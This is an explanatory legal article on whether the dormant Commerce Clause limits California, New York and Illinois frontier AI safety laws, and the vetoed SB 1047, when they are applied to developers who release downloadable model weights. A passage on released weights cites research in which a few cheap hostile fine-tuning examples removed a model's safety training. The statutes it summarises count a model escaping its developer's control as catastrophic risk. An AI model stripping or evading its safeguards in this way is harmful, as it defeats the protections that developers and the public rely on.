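# Dormant Commerce Clause limits on state regulation of downloadable AI models

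## The dormant Commerce Clause and the release of model weights

The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state laws that US courts infer from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. Lawyers call it "dormant" because it applies even where Congress has not used that power. The limit matters for artificial intelligence because Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of AI models, while California, New York and Illinois have placed safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as files that anyone, in any state, can download and keep. A state that applies safety duties to those files will often be regulating a company that operates elsewhere.

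### How a grant of power became a limit on the states

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". Those words do not forbid the states to do anything. The case for reading a prohibition into them is mostly historical, and Justice Samuel Alito set it out for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee Wine and Spirits Retailers Assn. v. Thomas* (2019). Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, states obstructed each other's trade. The Annapolis Convention met in 1786 to deal with the problem and called for the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, where delegates discussed the commerce power almost entirely as a way to remove state trade barriers. Alito thought it would be strange if the resulting document had no provision against state protectionism. Under the Court's long-standing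 interpretations, the other candidate clauses are too narrow to serve as that provision, since the Import-Export Clause covers only international trade and the Privileges and Immunities Clause does not protect corporations.

The courts took until the 1870s to settle on this reading. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), a dispute over a steamboat monopoly granted by New York, Chief Justice John Marshall ruled against the monopoly because it conflicted with a federal law, but he saw "great force" in the argument that the Commerce Clause alone barred it. His successor, Roger Taney, rejected that argument in 1847. The Supreme Court heard roughly 1,400 Commerce Clause cases before 1900, and according to Justia's *Power to Regulate Commerce*, constitutional lawyers long regarded the limit on the states as the more important half of the clause.

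The inference has had opponents from the start. Two days before the Philadelphia Convention submitted its draft, the delegates argued over whether states could still charge duties on ships. James Madison found the phrase "to regulate commerce" vague but thought it seemed to exclude such charges. Roger Sherman saw no danger in giving both Congress and the states power over trade, since Congress could override a state whenever the two conflicted. More recently, justices including Clarence Thomas and the late Antonin Scalia have objected to judges enforcing a rule that the text does not contain. Alito answered in *Tennessee Wine* that even in 1787 it would have been asking a lot of Congress to pass a law against every protectionist measure that a state or town might adopt.

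### Three rules

The doctrine now has three branches, of which the rule against discrimination has the widest support. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states unless the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose, a test that few laws pass. Tennessee failed it by requiring applicants for a first liquor store licence to have lived in the state for two years. "Basically all the justices" accept this rule, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion published by a16z, a venture capital firm that wants Congress, not the states, to govern the national AI market.

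The extraterritoriality rule bars a state from regulating conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. Its scope has been in dispute since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, 2023).

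The undue-burden test, or Pike test, is named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats in-state and out-of-state firms alike still fails this test if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

Challengers rarely accuse AI safety laws of discrimination, because these laws do not distinguish developers by home state. They define a frontier developer mainly by the amount of computation it uses in training, and sometimes by revenue. A company in San Francisco owes California the same duties as one in Austin, and local firms bear much of the burden because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. In the post *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Farlow, then a law student at Vanderbilt, found no unequal treatment of outsiders in any of the significant state AI laws and thought the laws were more vulnerable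 under the other two rules. The litigation so far is consistent with this view. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, a law aimed mainly at biased decisions by algorithms, its Commerce Clause claim concerned the Act's effect on out-of-state actors and the burden on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The justices disagree most about these parts of the doctrine.

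### What Congress can change

Congress can lift the limit because it comes from a power that belongs to Congress. The leading case is *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946). South Carolina taxed the premiums that Prudential, an out-of-state insurer, collected there. Prudential argued that the tax was discriminatory and that the Commerce Clause forbade it "of its own force". But Congress had just passed the McCarran Act, which declared that state regulation and taxation of insurance should continue. Prudential replied that Congress could not validate what the Constitution prohibited.

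The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Prudential's argument without deciding whether the tax was discriminatory. If Prudential were right, a clause written to give Congress power would restrict Congress itself. The Court also pointed to its own precedents. In the 1850s it had found that a bridge at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed river traffic, but it accepted a later statute in which Congress declared the bridge lawful. Much the same had happened with state liquor laws. So a state law that would fail while Congress is silent can stand once Congress consents to it.

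Congress can also do the opposite and preempt state law by displacing it with a valid federal law. It considered doing so for AI in 2025, when a budget bill included a moratorium on enforcing most AI-specific state laws, at first for ten years and later for five. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Farlow finds it somewhat ironic that the courts might now use the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down laws that the Senate had chosen to protect. But the vote did not give McCarran-style consent to state AI laws, because Congress enacted nothing about them, so the dormant Commerce Clause limits them as it did before.

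The executive branch has since pushed for preemption, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A president can send federal lawyers to court, but displacing state law takes an act of Congress or authority that Congress has delegated. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Commission has no such authority.

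A federal statute may come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that they circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Their FRONTIER Act is aimed at "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If it passed in that form, many disputes about state safety duties would end before a judge reached the dormant Commerce Clause. In November, though, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

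A federal floor would not necessarily protect stronger state laws from the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can decline to preempt a state law without authorising it, so a state relying on *Prudential* would want wording that plainly authorises its law.

### How a challenge reaches a judge

The plaintiff is usually a company that the law covers or a trade association representing such companies, and the defendant is usually the official who would enforce the law, most often the state's attorney general. The federal government sometimes intervenes. The Justice Department moved to intervene in xAI's Colorado case in April 2026, although its own complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause. Colorado replaced the Act in May, before any court had ruled.

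A plaintiff can challenge the law as a whole (a facial challenge) or its application to a particular party or act (an as-applied challenge). The choice matters a good deal for downloadable models. Suppose a state requires every frontier developer whose model is available to its residents to publish a safety plan. The state can easily defend applying the law to a company with offices and thousands of subscribers there, and valid applications like that one make it hard to persuade a court to strike down the whole law. A developer whose only link with the state is a stranger's download has a much better as-applied argument, but it could win and still leave the law in force for everyone else.

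Lawsuits take years, so plaintiffs often ask at the outset for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. They must show that they are likely to win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest.

Federal judges refused xAI such an order twice in 2026. In March the company failed to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge thought xAI had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry to show that it was likely to win. In September a court in Minnesota left in force a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. As quoted in the Minnesota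 Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the court thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, and it found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. Neither refusal settles whether the law is valid, but the California decision suggests that a developer of downloadable models would need evidence of what compliance costs it and why, and that a general account of how open releases work might not be enough.

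### What happens when a developer releases weights

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and a working model consists of the weights and the code to run them. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, copy, alter and run. The training data and the full training code often stay private, so many specialists avoid calling these models "open source".

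A developer releases a model's weights by uploading the files to a public repository such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Each download is a complete copy. Whoever holds it can run it offline, pass it to a friend or post it on another site (a mirror) without the developer's involvement or knowledge. Other people make compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

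People who download a model can also change how it behaves. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it takes a tiny fraction of the original effort. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten hostile examples, costing under 20 cents, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Users can do similar damage by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, and they warn that standard evaluations often miss the change.

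The developer cannot undo any of this. If it discovers a dangerous capability a week after release, it can delete the files from the repository and post a corrected version, but copies already downloaded keep working. A licence can prohibit particular uses, but the prohibition can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

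A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests through a website or programming interface and receive only the model's answers. The provider can therefore see and refuse any request, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model for every user at once. Hosting does not make a model safe. Qi and colleagues carried out their cheap attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service as well as on an open-weight model. But OpenAI could close that route afterwards, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. A hosted provider can also try to turn away users in a particular state. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on a16z's panel, thought an open-source developer might lose that ability once other people start redistributing its work.

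This changes when a safety duty can be useful. A state can require the provider of a hosted model to watch for misuse and stop it long after launch. With downloadable weights, the developer's control largely ends at the upload, so a duty to prevent misuse has to apply to testing and safeguards before release. Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI takes this approach to open-weight models because monitoring them after release is so difficult. In the United States, the same approach raises a constitutional problem because the work before release takes place wherever the developer is, which may well be in another state.

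### The Texas developer

A developer in Texas might train a capable model and post its weights on a public repository, free of charge. A second state, where the developer has no staff, office or paying customers, might require developers to test such models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. A resident of that state could download the weights and run the model at home, even though the developer did not seek out this user and may never learn of the download.

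The developer will say that everything the law regulates, from testing to the decision to publish, happened in Texas, and that if one download is enough for the law to apply, any state can set conditions on publishing a model anywhere in the country. The state will answer that the model is now running inside its borders, that its residents may be harmed, and that the developer chose to publish the model in a way that made it available in every state at once. Mezzina expects courts to look closely at whether a law covers only developers who direct their conduct towards the state, or also those whose product "somehow made it" there.

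The state treats its own developers the same way, so the rule against discrimination does not help the Texas company. Congress has neither authorised nor preempted the law. Whether the state may impose a safety duty on that release therefore depends on the extraterritoriality rule and the undue-burden test.

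## What state AI safety laws require and whom they reach

The dormant Commerce Clause protects the Texas developer only if the other state's law covers the developer. That depends on the law's in-state trigger, the link with the state that the law requires before it applies.

Legislators can tie a law to their state in several ways, and they can combine them. The narrowest laws cover only models developed in the state, so a New York law of this kind would not apply to a company that trains its models in Austin. A law can instead cover companies that do business in the state because they have offices, staff or customers there, or anyone who offers or deploys a model there ("deploying" is the usual statutory word for making a model available to others). A broader law applies when anyone uses the model in the state, even if the developer had no part in bringing it there. A law can also apply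 when the model causes harm in the state, wherever the developer and the user are.

For a popular hosted model, several of these links usually occur together. A provider with thousands of subscribers in Illinois does business there, offers its model there and knows that people use it there. With downloadable weights, one link can exist without the others. The Texas developer neither trains models nor does business in the second state, yet a resident of that state uses its model. Whether the developer "offers" the model there is arguable, since it posted the files for anyone to download without targeting anyone in particular. Harm could also occur in a state where nobody has downloaded the weights, for example if someone in Nevada uses the model to attack a hospital's computers in Illinois.

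The trigger determines which developers a law covers, but not how much of their conduct it governs. A state might cover only companies that do business there but regulate every model they release, including models offered only in other states. Another state might cover companies from all over the country, including many of the same ones, but regulate only what they offer to its own residents.

### Three laws with one template

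Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

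The three laws share most of their definitions, almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the California text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, regardless of where the revenue came from.

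The laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover ordinary harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help.

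| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computation threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency report at release; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Same, but no whistleblower protection | Same as California |
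| Further duties of large developers | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly outside audit |
| Time to report an incident (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
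| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In-state trigger | None | Model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state | None for most duties; the disclosure statement depends on developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |

A smaller company's transparency report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explains to what extent outside evaluators took part.

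The heavier duty is the framework, a document that a large developer must publish about how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and decides whether to deploy a model. None of the three laws sets a standard that the model has to meet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), California only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But developers must then comply with their own frameworks, so the laws regulate conduct as well as disclosure, under rules that the developer largely writes. For example, if a company's framework promises not to publish the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, and the company publishes them anyway, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

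Illinois goes furthest, with the first mandatory outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the framework and transparency duties, but does not have to test the model or approve a release.

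These thresholds keep most downloadable models out of the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above the threshold is probably higher, because developers often do not disclose how much computation they used, and it will grow as training runs get larger. A developer whose model falls below the threshold has no obligations under these laws, no matter how many people in California download the model.

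The civil penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold still has to publish the basic report and notify the state of incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention it. Such a company might struggle to show a real threat of enforcement, which a federal court would require before hearing a constitutional challenge. A company with more than $500 million in revenue will usually have paying customers in California or New York. Most companies that are likely to sue will therefore have clearer commercial ties to the regulating states than the Texas developer does.

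### How the definitions treat released weights

Under all three laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to it for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting weights on a public repository fits this definition well. The transparency report is due before or at release, so the Texas developer would have to publish it by the time it uploads the weights.

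An exception covers sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it, and Illinois extends the exception to research. This lets a developer give weights to outside testers before launch without a transparency report. A developer that posts weights for everyone would have trouble maintaining that it did so mainly for researchers once the public was using the model for other purposes.

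The laws do not prohibit open release, and their drafters seem to have expected some of it. The framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity, but only for "unreleased" weights. The laws also do not require developers to be able to shut a model down. CSIS notes that this requirement, one of the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, does not appear in any of the newer state bills it compared.

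These laws generally impose no duties on people who later alter a model's weights. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computation. A hobbyist who downloads a model and fine-tunes it for $50 has not used that much, even if the altered model is more dangerous than the original, and neither has the owner of a site that hosts a mirror. Illinois's definition is slightly less clear. It covers anyone who "trains" a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. Since the total for a model includes its original training run, someone could argue that even a small amount of fine-tuning of a frontier model counts. The more natural reading is that the trainer has to supply the threshold amount of computation, as in California.

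However, a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model appears to be deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" if it fine-tunes another company's weights and publishes the result. It would then have to publish a report.

The original developer does not have to file a new report each time someone else alters its model, but it may have to consider such alterations in advance. Catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm to which a deployment materially contributes, and it is easy to foresee that someone will fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, because this can be done so cheaply. A large developer that assesses an open release only in its original state would therefore omit much of the risk. The statutes do not expressly require a broader assessment, and a developer could defend a narrower one if its own framework provided for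 it.

The incident-reporting rules are poorly suited to downloadable models. One type of reportable incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. If the licence lets anyone modify the weights, most modification is authorised. Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable, as is a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and either could involve an altered copy. But the duty covers incidents pertaining to the developer's own frontier models, and it is unclear whether a version that others have heavily modified still counts as one. The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Texas developer cannot monitor the downloaded copies, so it may never learn enough to start that period.

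### Where each law applies

The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces does not limit the law's duties to companies in California, companies that do business there, or models used there. The "third party" in its definition of deploying could be anywhere. Taken literally, the statute requires a Texas company to publish a transparency report before it releases a frontier model to other Texans.

Section 1425 of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits every duty in the article to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The 2026 amendment replaced the original article but kept this limit.

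Lawyers have described the clause in opposite ways. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* observes that California has no similar clause and suggests that it could help protect the law from dormant Commerce Clause challenges. PYMNTS's summary of a commentary by five Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers on the original version describes the same words as "casting a wide jurisdictional net". MultiState's view is reasonable for hosted models, since a company that trains and runs a model in Texas and turns away New York users is outside the law. The clause excludes much less when the weights are downloadable, because it refers to the model rather than the company. If a student in Buffalo runs a copy at home, the model can be "operating" in New York, and the Texas developer would then be covered because of a stranger's actions.

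This reading fits awkwardly with the Act's timing, because the developer has to publish its report by the time it releases the model, when nobody in Buffalo has a copy yet. New York could argue that the developer deploys the model in New York by posting it, since people there can download it immediately. The Act does not settle whether a deployment happens where the developer uploads the files or wherever people can download them. The answer may determine whether a company that uploads from Texas has to comply from the first day.

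New York requires a second, narrower connection to the state for its disclosure statement, a filing about the company's ownership, offices and contacts. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the costs. The developer itself must act, so the student's use is not enough. It is again unclear whether a public upload counts as deploying in New York. A company that fails to file when required can owe $1,000 a day.

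Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same sentence about disclosure statements, but it omits New York's general scope clause. The Act therefore does not expressly tie its requirements for a framework, transparency report, incident reports and audits to Illinois, just as SB 53 does not tie its duties to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses how closely the three laws track each other. That is right about their thresholds and duties, but New York's law differs from the other two in which developers it covers.

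### How courts read a law with no geographic limit

A court might not read a statute like SB 53 literally, because courts often presume that legislators meant to regulate only their own state. The leading California case on this presumption is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a California Supreme Court decision about overtime pay.

Oracle, a California company, employed instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and sometimes worked in California. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked there. The instructors also sought overtime pay for work in other states under California's unfair competition law, a broad statute with no geographic limit. The court rejected this claim. It presumes that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern "occurrences outside the state" unless that intention is clearly expressed or can reasonably be inferred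 from the law's language, purpose, subject matter or history, and it found no such intention in the unfair competition law.

Oracle decided at its California headquarters not to pay the instructors overtime. This fact favoured the instructors, but the court thought it was not enough, because adopting a mistaken pay policy is not unlawful in the abstract. The unlawful act is failing to pay for the overtime, which the instructors had worked outside California. So a court applying *Sullivan* identifies what the statute makes unlawful and then asks where that happened.

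California could argue that its legislators must have meant SB 53 to cover developers everywhere, because a catastrophe in California could start with a model from any state. They also instructed courts to construe the act liberally. A Texas developer would reply that the act already applies to developers in California, and that its text does not mention conduct elsewhere. The developer's argument seems stronger. A general concern about catastrophic risk is some evidence that the legislature wanted a broad law, but if a serious purpose were enough on its own to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality, the presumption would rarely matter.

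The result of the second step depends on the duty. If the Texas developer fails to publish a framework on its website, the failure probably occurs in Texas, where it runs its business. If it fails to send an incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services, California could argue that the reporting duty is local because the report was due there. But the report's destination alone cannot create a duty to send it, so California would still need another reason why the law covers this developer.

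*Sullivan* would be less helpful to a company with customers in California. The court repeated its earlier view that a company ordinarily has to learn and obey the law of each state where it chooses to do business. A judge who wanted to limit SB 53's territorial reach could use this reasoning to read the law as covering developers with offices, users or releases in California. But the judge would be adding a condition that the legislature left out, and judges might disagree about which one to add.

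Courts can also narrow a statute's reach, because they avoid a reading that raises serious constitutional doubts if the words reasonably allow another. In *Sullivan*, Oracle argued that the court should read the overtime law narrowly to avoid a Commerce Clause problem. It compared companies that send employees to several states with trucking companies that face conflicting state rules on trailer length and mud flaps. The court rejected the argument, calling the supposed burdens "entirely conjectural" and noting that no out-of-state employer was a party. So a developer that wants a narrow reading on constitutional grounds must first show a serious problem. The statute's wording must also allow that reading. A court can read "a frontier developer" as "a frontier developer with a link to California", but it could not add that limit to a statute that expressly covered developers anywhere in the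 world.

The reading of a statute that each side prefers can depend on the type of lawsuit. In a suit to strike down SB 53, the challenger benefits if the law covers the whole country, and California benefits if it does not. If California instead sued a Texas developer for a penalty, each side would want to make the other's argument. A federal judge's reading of a state statute is not final, because the state's highest court decides what the statute means. The judge can predict that court's answer or, where the state allows it, ask the court directly, as the federal appeals court did in *Sullivan*. *Sullivan* governs only California statutes. A court deciding how far the Illinois law extends would apply Illinois's rules of interpretation, and it would have to explain why legislators wrote an Illinois link into the section on disclosure statements but left it out of the others.

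If a court finds that applying SB 53 to a particular developer is unconstitutional, the law provides that its other applications survive. The New York act has a similar clause, but it refers only to invalid parts of the text, not invalid applications. A New York court could probably still limit its ruling to one developer, though the statute gives less support for doing so.

### Five hypothetical laws

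The enacted laws combine mild duties with unclear triggers, so it is hard to tell which feature would create legal problems. Five simpler, hypothetical laws separate these features. In each, "covered weights" are the weights of a model that exceeds the enacted laws' computation threshold.

- **Law A:** No developer anywhere may release covered weights without first testing the model for dangerous capabilities and preparing a safety plan.
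- **Law B:** A developer that does business in the state must take those steps before every release of covered weights, wherever the release takes place.
- **Law C:** No one may offer covered weights to people in the state without those steps.
- **Law D:** A developer is liable for harm in the state that reasonable care before release would have prevented.
- **Law E:** A developer that does business in the state must publish a safety framework and report incidents.

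| | In-state trigger | Does it cover the Texas developer? | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A | None | Yes | SB 53 and most of SB 315 in reach, but not in duties |
| Law B | Doing business | No, unless free downloads count as business | None |
| Law C | Offering the weights | Probably, if a public upload counts as an offer to everyone who can download it | RAISE Act in reach, but not in duties |
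| Law D | Harm | Yes, once harm occurs there | Ordinary negligence law |
| Law E | Doing business | No, unless free downloads count as business | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 in duties |

All three enacted laws are closest overall to Law E because they mainly require publication and reporting. Unlike Law E, SB 53 has no trigger. If a California court limited SB 53 to developers that do business in the state, the two would be nearly the same. The RAISE Act has Law E's duties and a trigger like Law C's, but it is broader than Law C because it also covers models that someone else operates in New York. SB 315 adds a yearly audit to Law E's duties, and like SB 53, it has no trigger for most of its duties.

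Law C is worded as a ban on what "no one" may do, so it could apply to a repository such as Hugging Face or to a person who reposts the weights, as well as to the developer. The enacted laws place their safety duties only on developers, so a mirror site has no safety duties under them. A state that wanted to stop its residents from downloading an untested model would find it hard to do so without also regulating these other suppliers.

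None of the three statutes is much like Law D. They create no liability to the victims of a catastrophe, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. But all three leave other legal duties and remedies in place, including negligence law, under which someone who carelessly causes injury may have to pay damages. New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Developers who release downloadable weights will often be able to make that argument, because the person who used the model or removed its safeguards usually has no connection to them.

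No state has enacted Law A, B or C. The closest was SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

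## The dispute over California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their largest AI models for catastrophic risks and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted largely let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. SB 1047 would have restricted that choice, and the dispute was partly about whether California could do this to developers outside the state.

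### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

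Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's attorney general.

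SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

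Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Even then, it could not release the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

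The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused injury, death or loss of property, or was an imminent threat to public safety. An injunction could be sought before any harm occurred, which matters for downloadable weights because a court order is of little use after the upload.

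### Copies outside the developer's control

Early versions of the bill seemed to extend the shutdown duty to copies that other people had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, called the duty "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". Lawmakers rewrote the duty several times.

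| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Effect on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The model and all copies and derivatives, on all computers | Impossible to comply with after an open release |
| Early June | The model, copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for some standard licences | Probably exempt, but the wording was hard to follow |
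| Later in June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that a developer controls | Probably exempt |
| Final, August | Training, and the models and derivatives that a developer controls | Exempt |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version as requiring a "kill switch" for every copy of a model unless the developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's offline laptop. The Assembly committee's amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model instead of the model itself, and excluded derivatives that the developer did not control.

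Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, still objected. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the duty still applied to every covered model because the condition about control was attached only to derivatives. He read the wording correctly, but the bill also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was probably exempt already. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two more amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August, and the final text applied the condition to covered models as well.

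The final bill did not require developers to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but the safeguards it required and its bar on release both covered derivatives, including those in other people's hands. Developers therefore had to consider those copies before release, which was the more serious constraint on open weights. If users can easily strip out a model's safeguards, a developer cannot rely on them to justify an open release, and the decision depends on what the model could do without them. A company might have been able to offer a dangerous model through its own servers, with monitoring, when it could not lawfully post the model's weights.

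The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that developers could guarantee so much. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy until the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computation that made the original a covered model. The committee compared this threshold with leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. The committee's remedy was to let a regulator adjust the threshold later.

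The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which, read literally, left out the cheap alterations that people worried about most. A developer could have used this gap in its defence, but not with much confidence, because the protocol still had to address the removal of safeguards and a court could have found that the original model "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy did.

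Open-source advocates thought the bill would do lasting damage. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) described the restrictions as a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, warned Wiener that the shutdown duty and liability for what others did with a model would deter open releases. Ramaswamy wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A developer's duties fell only on those who did the initial training or fine-tuned above the threshold.

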